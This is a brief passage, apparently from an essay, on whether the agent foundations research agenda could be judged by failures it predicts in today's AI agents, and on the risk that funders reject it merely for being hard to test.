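For a quicker test, supporters would have to name a failure that their theory predicts in today's AI agents and that machine-learning researchers don't expect. If the failure appeared, it would be good evidence that the theory describes something real. But Soares's main worry was about AI smarter than people, so supporters could reasonably decline to have the agenda judged by how present systems behave. A funder who insisted on such a test might then reject agent foundations because it is hard to test, without learning whether it is any good.
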